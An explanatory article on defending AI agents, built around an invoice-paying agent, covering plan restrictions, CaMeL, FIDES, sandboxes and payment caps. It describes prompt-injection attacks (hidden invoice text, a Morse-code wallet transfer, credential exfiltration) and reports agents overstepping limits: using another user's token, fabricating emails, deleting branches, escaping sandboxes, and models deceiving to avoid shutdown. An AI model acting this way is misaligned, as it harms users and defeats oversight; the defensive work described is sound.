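# Limiting the damage from a compromised AI agent: restricted plans and human review before execution

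## How one bad plan becomes real harm

An AI agent is software in which a language model, a program trained to continue text, decides what to do and then does it through tools that can, for example, send an email, run a command or move money. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, whereas an agent goes on to act on its answer. The agent turns a request into a plan before it acts, and the plan may be bad because the model misread something or because an attacker slipped it false instructions. Limits on what a plan can contain or reach can help prevent a bad plan from causing harm, as can human review, which requires a person to approve the plan before it runs.

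### The agent pipeline

Most agents run the same loop, which Dehghantanha (2026) describes in *SoK* and uses as the basis for a survey of attacks on such systems. A user supplies a goal, and a planner, usually a language model, breaks it into steps, deciding which actions to take and in what order. The system picks a tool for the next step, runs it and adds the result to its working memory. It repeats this until it has met the goal, used up its budget or refused to continue. The whole chain is called the agent pipeline. The component that carries out the planned actions is the executor, which is often ordinary software that turns a step such as "email this file to this address" into a call to the mail server.

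An agent in a company's accounts department might process invoices that suppliers send as PDFs to a shared inbox. For a £4,200 invoice from a cleaning firm, the planner might write five steps: extract the amount and bank details, find the matching purchase order, compare it with the invoice, draft a payment of £4,200, and email the auditor a copy of the invoice with a short explanation. The executor carries out the steps in order, querying a database for the second, sending a request to the bank's payment interface for the fourth and calling the mail server for the fifth. If nothing in the pipeline stops it, the drafted payment goes to the bank a moment later.

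All of this needs the company's credentials: a login for the purchase records, a key to the payment interface, and the right to send mail from the company's address. The supplier has none of them. But the supplier's text shapes the plan that the executor follows, so an outsider can influence how the accounts department's access is used. The bank's system can't detect this because it receives a well-formed request with valid credentials, so it pays. For this reason, Dehghantanha assumes that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and treats it as an untrusted generator of code whose output the rest of the system must validate before executing it.

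### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal and works towards it, but takes a step that the user would not have approved. Anthropic attributes all three incidents that it names from its internal log to this behaviour. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a codebase) from a remote repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, to an internal computing cluster. In the third, an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database, which a live service depends on. In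 an example adapted from the same log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Such actions are hard to spot because they look like competent problem-solving.

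Anthropic described the same pattern in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. During internal use, the model needed to log in to GitHub, so it found and used a misplaced token that it had identified as another user's. In a set of deliberately impossible tasks, testers asked it to forward an email that was not in the inbox. Sometimes it wrote the email itself using invented information and sent it. Standing instructions discouraging such workarounds did not eliminate them. An overeager invoice agent may likewise invent a supplier's confirmation if the auditor wants one and none exists.

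This behaviour also occurs outside programmers' tools. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence and cyber security agency, reported that an AI agent carrying out a user's request had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

An honest mistake is an error about the facts. For example, the agent may treat a shared resource as a test copy or take someone else's branch for its own. The invoice agent might confuse two suppliers with nearly the same name and pay the wrong one. In a similar case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's. Honest mistakes are not always easy to tell apart from overeagerness. Anthropic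 counts the deletion of the branches as overeager behaviour, even though it began with a misread instruction.

Prompt injection needs an attacker, who plants instructions in material that the agent will read to turn it from the user's task to the attacker's. A dishonest supplier could add a line of white text on a white background to an invoice, telling any AI system that processes the document to pay a different account and leave the auditor out. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this works. Older injection attacks, in which an attacker smuggles database commands into a web form, can be properly fixed because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the invoice as one run of text and predicts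 what comes next from all of it. Developers can make the attack harder by training the model to give less weight to instructions found in documents, or by marking the documents as data, but David C thinks it may never be possible to rule it out.

A misaligned model, the last of the four, pursues a goal of its own. For example, an invoice agent might leave its own errors out of its notes to the auditor to avoid being replaced. Anthropic had not seen this in practice when it wrote the post, though it said it checks every model for it before release. However, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and warns of agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. The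 incident record is weakest as evidence about misaligned models, since a model that hid its aims well would leave few incidents to log.

The list leaves out a user who asks for something harmful, whether from malice or carelessness. Anthropic's later post *How we contain Claude across products* counts this as a separate risk. Unlike the other risks, this one may produce a plan that faithfully follows the request, so asking the same user to approve it will achieve little.

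Better models do not eliminate these problems. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its own models have broken out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for running code, to finish a task.

### Blast radius, least privilege and the confused deputy

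Whatever the cause, the harm depends on what the agent can reach and how long the failure continues. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the greatest harm that one failure can cause before something stops it. If the invoice agent's key can pay any account up to the full balance, its blast radius includes the full balance and every document it could attach to an email. An agent that misreads the currency on one supplier's invoices may lose only a few hundred pounds on each payment, but a great deal by the end of the quarter if nobody notices the error.

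Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the potential damage has grown with the models' abilities and access. By May 2026, Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to give it a year earlier.

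The oldest remedy is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task needs. Computer scientists had stated the principle by the mid-1970s as a protection against accidents and errors as much as against intruders. It applies directly to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate says that an agent's privileges determine how much risk it can introduce, and gives the hypothetical example of a procurement agent. For convenience, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's privileges, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments.

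The guidance calls this a confused deputy, a term from Norm Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy had worked with a commercial time-sharing system on which customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory as the statistics, and a customer gave the compiler the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

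Every line of the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and the operators. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority it was using. The invoice agent is in the same position, because it pays with the company's authority but takes the name of the account from an outside document.

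Least privilege would have limited the damage without preventing it. If the operators had let the compiler write only to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived, but a customer could still have named the statistics file and ruined it. A deputy needs some authority to be useful, and anyone who confuses it can misuse that authority. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for a file the customer could already write to. The compiler would use that capability for the debugging output and its own for the statistics.

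David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy, for which no repair of this kind exists. In practice, this means judging the impact of an injection by what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The post also relays a stricter rule, that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Followed strictly, this rule would stop the invoice agent from paying anyone, because a supplier has no right to draw on the company's account. An organisation that wants the agent to make payments therefore has to accept some remaining risk and contain it.

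### Bounding harm and detecting it

Limits reduce the size of the loss. Suppose the bank's interface accepts payments from the agent only to suppliers already on file, up to £5,000 each and £20,000 a day. An injected instruction to send £300,000 to a new account then fails, even if nobody is watching. The limit works whether or not anyone recognises the attack, and it also stops mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point. Anthropic notes that if credentials never enter the environment where the agent runs, they can't be leaked from it by a user, an attacker or the model itself. Allowing a planner to write only certain types of step is also a limit, applied earlier in the pipeline.

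But an agent can still do harm within its limits. It can pay a £4,200 invoice twice or pay the wrong supplier on the list, and a daily cap of £20,000 lets it misspend £100,000 in a five-day week if nobody notices the error. Tighter limits also make the agent less useful. Anthropic describes one of its products in which Claude runs code in a temporary container with no access to the user's files. This keeps the possible damage to a minimum, but it also greatly restricts the work that the agent can do.

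Review lowers the chance that a bad plan runs. A person who compares a draft payment with last week's ledger can refuse a duplicate that is small enough to fit under a payment cap. But review helps only when the reviewer notices the problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a controlled experiment in which human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Replacing the reviewer with a classifier, a model trained or instructed to flag dangerous actions, changes the miss rate but doesn't bring it to zero. When a bad plan gets past review, the loss is whatever the agent's access allows. A cap keeps a missed payment small, so the two controls partly cover each other's gaps.

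Restricted plans and human review both belong before execution. Filters on what the agent reads can catch some injections, but they can't catch an honest mistake, where the invoice is genuine and the agent makes the error in planning. All four causes take the same form once the agent proposes an action, and Anthropic gives the same defence for each, which is to block the action. Stepping in afterwards is often too late, because the company may not get a payment back and nobody can unsend an email to the auditor. Harm can also spread, since the agent uses the result of one step to plan the next, and other systems may rely on that result.

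The records may not reveal the problem. Anthropic notes that after a poisoned document steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The Australian Signals Directorate makes the same point about its procurement agent, whose fraudulent approvals look legitimate in an audit because they carry a trusted identity. There is less reason to check an action beforehand when it is easy to undo. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without checking each edit, because version control keeps the earlier text and the user can review the changes later.

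## Restricting what the planner can produce

The harm a plan can do depends partly on the language the planner writes it in. Some planners write shell commands, which are text instructions for the operating system, so they can propose anything the agent's account on the machine allows. Others can only fill in a short form, which rules out most harmful plans.

### Narrowing the invoice agent's plan

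Suppose the invoice agent's planner is allowed to write shell commands. It writes a single script to carry out all five steps for the cleaning firm's £4,200 invoice. If hidden text in the PDF makes the planner follow an attacker's instructions, the script can pay any account, alter a purchase order to match a forged invoice, email supplier contracts to a stranger, delete the inbox or install a program. A mistake by the planner can be almost as bad. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that a similar assistant that sorts a user's files might delete a large number of them with no attacker involved.

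With a stricter executor, each step in the planner's list must name one of five tools: `read_invoice`, `find_order`, `compare`, `draft_payment` or `send_email`. A program refuses any plan that names another tool. None of the five deletes mail, installs software or edits purchase orders, so plans that call for a tool to do so are refused. But if each tool takes a line of free text, the payment step might read `draft_payment("£4,200 to account 12345678")`, and an attacker can change the sum, the account or both. The email tool can still send anyone any document the agent can read. The text can also contain code. If `find_order` pastes its text into a database query, that text may include a database command. Dehghantanha warns about loosely defined tool inputs of this sort and cites a study that found 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks that could let an attacker run code remotely.

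Typed arguments close off much of that route. The tool's definition, or schema, gives each argument a name and a type, and a program checks both before anything runs. The step becomes `draft_payment(account=12345678, pence=420000, invoice=8817)`, where the account must have eight digits and the other two must be whole numbers. None of these fields can hold a database command, but they would still accept the attacker's account number or an amount with an extra zero. Similarly, a field for email addresses would accept the attacker's address.

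The company can go further and let the planner choose only from pre-approved values. The planner picks a supplier from the 200 on file, and the executor looks up the bank details in the company's own records, ignoring those on the invoice. The email tool has one recipient, the auditor, and one possible attachment, the invoice itself. The payment step is now `draft_payment(supplier="CLEANCO", pence=420000, invoice=8817)`, with a ceiling of £5,000. The planner can no longer pay anyone who isn't on file, but it can still pay the wrong supplier, overpay the right one, pay the same invoice twice or send the auditor a misleading note. The restriction also delays payment to new suppliers until someone updates the list.

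A plan of only permitted steps can still be far too long. Forty payments of £5,000 to suppliers on file would cost £200,000. A plan with at most *n* payments of at most *c* pounds each can misspend no more than *n* × *c*. If the company limits each plan to five steps, with at most one payment and one email, the most a plan can misspend falls to £5,000. The remaining harmful plans contain one wrong payment to a known supplier, one misleading email, or both. This limit applies to each plan separately, so a dishonest supplier who submits forty invoices gets forty plans. Only a limit outside the planner, such as a daily cap at the bank, can stop that.

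Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe an even stricter design, the action selector. The model matches each request to one of a few prepared actions and never receives the results of those actions, so text in an invoice can't influence it. But developers have to prepare every action in advance, and the agent loses most of the flexibility that made a language model worth using.

### AnovaX, a working plan checker

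*AnovaX* (Sinha, 2026) describes a desktop voice assistant, written in about 1,800 lines of Python, that applies several of these restrictions at once. Its planner, which runs on Google's Gemini model, must return each plan as structured data, with a list of steps that each name a tool and its parameters. Ten of the eleven tools act directly: open an app, type text, press keys, search the web, search YouTube, take a screenshot, tell the time, tell the date, wait, and speak. The eleventh hands part of the task back to the planner, which writes a sub-plan for it.

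Before any step runs, a function checks the whole plan. It rejects the plan if any step names a tool outside the eleven allowed. It also limits each plan to eight steps, each wait to five seconds and nesting to two levels of sub-plans. Nesting can multiply the number of steps. If each of eight steps called for a sub-plan of eight steps, and each of those did the same, the bottom level would have 512 steps. AnovaX therefore also stops after dispatching twenty steps for one spoken command.

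The same function checks every sub-plan and every batch of steps the planner proposes when trying to recover from a failure. Otherwise, the planner could get a forbidden step past the checker by putting it in a sub-plan. Sinha adds that an attack has to get past the filter a second time on the way back in. This adds little protection, since a harmful plan that satisfies the rules once will satisfy them again.

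The function also searches the user's words and every text parameter for about thirty forbidden patterns, including `rm -rf` (which deletes files), `sudo` (which grants administrator rights) and the word "password". Sinha calls the list of permitted tools "load-bearing" and considers the blocklist weaker. The blocklist lets through anything the developer didn't think of, which a list of permitted tools would exclude. An attacker needs only one harmful phrase missing from the blocklist, and there are many ways to write the same command. The blocklist also stops harmless requests, such as a web search for advice on choosing a strong password.

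AnovaX's permitted tools are so broad, though, that it still relies heavily on the blocklist. A plan could use three permitted tools to open a terminal, type a command and press Enter. Only the blocklist's thirty patterns would then limit what the planner could run in the shell. Sinha acknowledges that the checker does nothing about attacks that use only permitted tools, such as opening a phishing page. How often the checker would stop a real attack is unknown. Sinha tried 13 kinds of request by hand, five times each, and only one kind was something the assistant should refuse.

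### Fixing the plan before reading the invoice

AnovaX's function examines a finished plan, regardless of what influenced it. Other designs control what can influence the plan. The simplest is plan-then-execute. As *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes it, the planner writes the whole plan before any tool returns outside material, and nothing can change the plan afterwards. The invoice agent would write its five steps from the accounts department's request alone, so hidden text in the PDF couldn't add a sixth step that sends contracts to a stranger.

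It could still change what goes into the five steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add another email or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message. An invoice agent is more exposed, because the amount and bank details may also come from the untrusted document.

How much usefulness an agent loses to these restrictions depends on its task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because its choice of actions rarely depends on what the emails say. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer run another query based on the results. These are judgements, as the paper reports no completion rates for its six patterns.

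One of those patterns, called map-reduce, limits what the agent receives from the documents. To collect a month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, the agent gives each file to a separate model, which can only answer yes or no when asked whether the file contains an invoice. An attacker could write a malicious file that gets a yes and is emailed with the invoices, but they could do the same by sending a fake invoice. The malicious file can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

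In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a more general separation called the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model reads the user's request, makes the plan and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. For example, when the quarantined model extracts an invoice total, ordinary software stores it in a variable. The privileged model can then write an instruction to pay the amount in that variable without receiving the amount itself. An attacker who manipulates the quarantined model controls the contents of the variable, but not what the privileged model does with it.

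### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, builds this separation into a programming system. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short Python program. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. For the invoice agent, a simplified program might be:

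```
invoice = read_invoice(8817)
claim = quarantined_model("extract supplier and amount", invoice)
order = find_order(claim.supplier)
if order.amount == claim.amount:
    draft_payment(order.supplier, order.amount)
send_email("auditor", invoice)
```

The invoice's text affects which order the program finds and whether it drafts a payment, but the text can't add a payment or a recipient. A policy could also block any payment whose account number came from the invoice rather than from the supplier records.

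*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that every run stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may select one of the plan's existing branches, like the `if` above, but can't create a new one. Policies protect the values inside the tool calls, and how well they do so depends on the rules that someone writes.

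The same researchers tested systems in which several agents share a job and each runs CaMeL without any policies. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it gets an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the paths in its program. In some runs, another agent returned records for a different machine or date range, and the program continued with the wrong data. An invoice agent could similarly compare an invoice with the wrong month's order.

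In a separate test with planted injections, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with it. Almost all of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test shows little of the benefit for the newest models. But the benchmark contains a limited set of attacks, so this result doesn't make CaMeL redundant. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested.

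The attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited a handover between agents. One agent pasted text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another, and the receiving agent treated the text as a trusted request. A 2026 extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. No attack succeeded against it, but the average completion rate for equipment tasks fell by a further 3.2 points.

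*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python for the plan. CaMeL allows only part of the language, but features such as dynamic typing and exceptions still make a program hard to analyse before it runs. The paper proposes a smaller language designed for security, with bounded loops and simple conditions. These limits would restrict programs much as typed fields and step limits restrict the invoice form.

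### FIDES and information-flow labels

FIDES, a planner from Microsoft, chooses one step at a time without needing a complete plan in advance, and it tracks what has influenced each choice. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how it attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines data, it also combines the labels. A summary of trusted and untrusted text is therefore untrusted (T ⊔ U = U). If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

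FIDES uses the labels to determine which tool calls are allowed. A consequential call, such as a payment, is allowed only if the planner chose it using only trusted data. For a call that sends data out, the policy may require that every recipient have permission to read the data. To keep the planner's context trusted, FIDES puts untrusted text in variables. The planner may open a variable, but this makes the planner's context untrusted, and the policy then blocks later payments.

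The planner can also ask a quarantined model a question whose answer must be yes or no, or come from a fixed list. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among 200 suppliers carries fewer than eight. Neither leaves much room for an injected instruction, so a policy may allow the answer to influence a payment, although an attacker can still make the answer wrong.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with planted attacks. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 152 injections succeeded against an undefended agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. This result depends on correct labels, which the researchers assigned by marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no such list of the attacks it will face. The table gives the completion rates without attacks and the share of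 tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Setting | Undefended agent | FIDES with policies | Tasks whose steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The losses are largest in banking and messaging, where the steps most often depend on data. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the policy is designed to prevent this. Few travel tasks depend on data in this way, and a stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate in travel from 41% to 68%. Better models can therefore recover some of the losses, but they can't complete a banking task that the policy forbids.

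A 2026 successor, Prudentia, gives the planner the policies. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that a planner without the policies violates them needlessly, for example by opening a variable when it doesn't have to. Prudentia's planner must justify opening a variable and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

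Kolluri and colleagues also dispute the usual way of measuring how much these restrictions reduce task completion. Earlier studies found that designs like CaMeL and FIDES lose up to 30% of completed tasks, but they compared agents that had to work alone with an undefended agent that could take any action unchecked. If a person has to approve each of the undefended agent's consequential actions, it completes only 24.3% of tasks without help. Compared with that agent, a restricted agent can do more by itself. *APPA* (2026) deals with the actions that a policy blocks. It uses rules the organisation has registered to work out permitted ways to continue, so the planner doesn't have to guess.

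CaMeL, FIDES and their successors defend mainly against injected instructions. If the planner misunderstands the accounts department's request, it will write the wrong plan before it reads any untrusted data, and the interpreter will execute that plan as written. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged the transactions by their size without reading the descriptions, and changed the password. No policy blocked the change, because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

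### What a permitted plan can still do

Free text is often the least restricted part of a plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection can make an assistant hide sensitive data in an outgoing email using non-printing characters, which even a vigilant user might miss. The invoice agent's note to the auditor goes to the right person and passes every type check, but it may falsely state that a manager has already accepted a mismatch between the invoice and the order. The company could replace the note with a template that contains the invoice number, the amount and one of four standard reasons. This would prevent an attacker from adding text, but the agent could no longer explain an unusual case.

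A permitted tool that runs code undoes most of the other restrictions. If the company gives the invoice agent a `run_python` tool to add up line items, a plan with a single valid step can contain any program. The worst case is then as bad as with the shell, except for what a sandbox prevents. The company can avoid this by providing a tool that only adds, but coding agents usually need a shell. *Flowsh* (2026) therefore extends information-flow labels to the shell. It stores each file's label with the file, so the label persists across sessions and restarts. The planner can still write any command, but the labels restrict what a command may do with untrusted or confidential data.

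The planner can't always know every step in advance. An invoice may cover two orders, or refer to a credit note that the agent has to find. The planner can prepare for such cases by writing branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes the whole plan, including branches, before any model looks at the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete as an ordinary agent, the restricted version completed 28% at the first attempt. Counting a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded raises this to 57%, but assumes that someone can tell which attempt to keep.

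Attackers can also exploit a plan's branches. Someone who controls part of a web page may be able to mislead the agent about what is on the screen, so that it takes a harmful branch already in the plan. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested 74 such attacks in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against the branching design, hardly less than the 90.5% against an ordinary agent. Control-flow integrity held throughout but gave little protection, because the attacks did their harm through the choice of branch and the values inside permitted actions.

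The same paper proposes a remedy, COBRA, which attaches limits to each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. The limits cover which sites the branch may contact and, where a site description is available, which values it may put in important fields. If a payment needs an account number that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, COBRA asks the user for it during planning. None of the paper's attacks succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the ordinary completion rate. The researchers designed those attacks to test COBRA's protections, so its results on four other benchmarks are more informative. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks on those benchmarks.

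COBRA does not verify that the condition for a branch is true, and it does not count permitted requests. An invoice agent with these protections could still pay a genuine supplier £4,200 for cleaning that never took place, or pay for the same cleaning twice.

Each addition to the form makes the agent more useful but also increases the harm its worst plan could do. Suppose nine invoices in ten match a purchase order, so the company gives up almost no usefulness by taking the supplier from a list and the amount from the order. The tenth may need a new bank account, a credit note or a written explanation. If the company widens the form to allow these, the form will also accept a new bank account for the nine routine invoices, and an attacker will use whichever invoice is easiest to forge. Similarly, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building agents for particular applications because they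 doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. The company may do better to keep the narrow form and give the tenth invoice to an employee.

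## Enforcing limits outside the model and keeping actions reversible

A narrow form protects the company only if the agent has no other way to act. An agent that finds a spare bank key in a configuration file can pay anyone without filling in the form. And if the company widens the form for unusual invoices, something else has to block the bad payments it now lets through. So the company also needs controls on the actions themselves, in software that the model can't change. Where the company can make actions reversible, it can undo mistakes that get past those controls.

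### Following one payment

Suppose the form now accepts new bank accounts, and hidden text in the cleaning firm's invoice makes the planner propose paying the £4,200 to an attacker's account.

The payment needs a credential, but the agent doesn't have to hold it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends that the agent only name the service it needs, while trusted software outside the model adds the credential to the request. The attacker can still make the agent request a payment but can't make it email the key to someone else. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete and cover only the operations the job needs. For the invoice agent, this might be a credential that can only create payments from one account and expires after ten minutes.

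The invoice agent has one job, so the company can list its permissions by hand. This is harder for a general office assistant, whose tasks vary. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a way to choose permissions automatically, using 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. Each task needed some of 15 possible permissions. Giving each agent only its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure that came from granting all 15, with riskier permissions counting for more. Adding a small language model that predicted the needed permissions from the task description raised the reduction to 84.4%.

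That figure includes permissions the system withheld by mistake. About 21% of the test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, and Noyan had set 10% as the most a company could accept in practice. An attacker who can influence the task description may also be able to obtain extra permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such systems by their mistaken refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

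If the agent doesn't hold a bank key, it may look for one elsewhere on the machine. A sandbox restricts which files and programs the agent can reach. The sandbox for Anthropic's Claude Code lets the agent read files but limits where it can write, and it blocks network access by default. So the agent might read a key it finds but couldn't send it anywhere. Claude Cowork, a product for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folder the user selected, so the code can't read a key stored elsewhere.

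In an exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by hiding the file or blocking the outgoing request. Sandboxes can fail too, and developers have disclosed incidents in which their agents left test environments.

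Network limits are usually a list of addresses the agent may contact. The invoice agent needs the purchase records, the mail server and the bank's payment interface. But an approved address may offer more functions than the agent needs. Claude Cowork needed access to Anthropic's servers, and a security researcher found that a malicious file could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account, and the network filter allowed it because Anthropic's address was approved.

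Anthropic fixed this by checking whose key each request carried as well as its destination. The invoice company has a similar problem if the bank's interface also lets customers add payees or raise their payment limits. Approving the bank's address would let the agent use those functions too, unless a program between the agent and the bank passes only payment requests.

The £4,200 payment request goes to an approved address, so it gets through the network limits. It then reaches the policy check, a fixed rule outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed action. The rule compares the account with the company's supplier records, finds no match and refuses the payment.

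Two agents with cryptocurrency wallets lost large sums without such a rule. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an attacker gave Grok, a chatbot, a Morse-code message containing a hidden transfer instruction. Grok decoded it and passed it to a second bot, which sent the attacker about $150,000 in tokens. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, sent a stranger about $450,000 in tokens after a request for about $320, apparently by mistake. A program can check either payment against a cap or a list of approved recipients without knowing whether an attack or an error caused it. The program must also protect those limits from tampering, since Grok's attacker had first raised Grok's permissions by sending its wallet a membership token.

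A policy check can also require a person to approve a payment. In an example in *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor on its own, but a person has to approve a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. The check has to run on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker can otherwise exploit an old decision to allow access.

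### Limits on the total

The policy check covers one payment at a time, so a dishonest supplier on file can still submit a series of invoices that each pass. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (2026), a survey of payment systems for agents, warns that rules for single transactions miss this kind of overspending. Several agents can also divide the payments between them so that none exceeds its own limit. The company therefore needs a limit on total payments across all its agents, such as the £20,000 daily limit its bank enforces.

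Payments within a daily limit can still add up over a week, as *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) points out in a discussion of cryptocurrency wallets. The paper argues that an agent's permission to pay needs limits on amount, recipient and time.

Keeping an accurate total is harder when payments overlap. Suppose the agent has spent £15,000 of its £20,000 limit and requests two payments of £4,000 at once. If the software checks both before it records either, both pass and the total reaches £23,000. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem when metering resources such as tool calls and data transfers. The system reserves the most a request could use before sending it, then records the actual amount afterwards. If it can't tell whether the request went through, it counts the full reservation as used. Applied to payments, the same method would refuse the second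 £4,000.

The same money can also be counted twice when one agent gives work to another. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, deducts the second agent's budget from the first agent's. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by handing over a negative amount. The developers fixed the error, but it shows why a company shouldn't rely on a single counter. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets for model use, recommends a cap at the service provider, with a separate limit for each agent under that cap. For the invoice agent, the outer cap would be the one at the bank.

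A rate limit controls how quickly the agent can use up its budget. If the agent can make one payment of up to £5,000 every 15 minutes, an attacker needs 45 minutes to spend £20,000. This gives the company some time to notice and stop the agent, but it doesn't reduce the loss if nobody is watching.

A total can be accurate even if the money went to the wrong people. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an original recipient and one alternative for each payment, and lets the agent switch at most one payment to its alternative. The business later decides to switch the payment of 12. The payments are due before the settlement service can verify this decision, and an attacker controls the agent.

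One possible control is a cap on the total paid to alternative recipients. The cap has to be at least 12 so that the agent can switch the large payment to its alternative recipient, as the business wants. But the attacker can instead pay 12 to the original recipient of the large payment and 4 to each of the three alternative recipients of the small ones. The alternatives receive 12 in total, which is within the cap, and the batch total is still 24, as planned. Each payment has an approved recipient, the right amount and a valid signature, yet all 24 units go to the wrong recipients.

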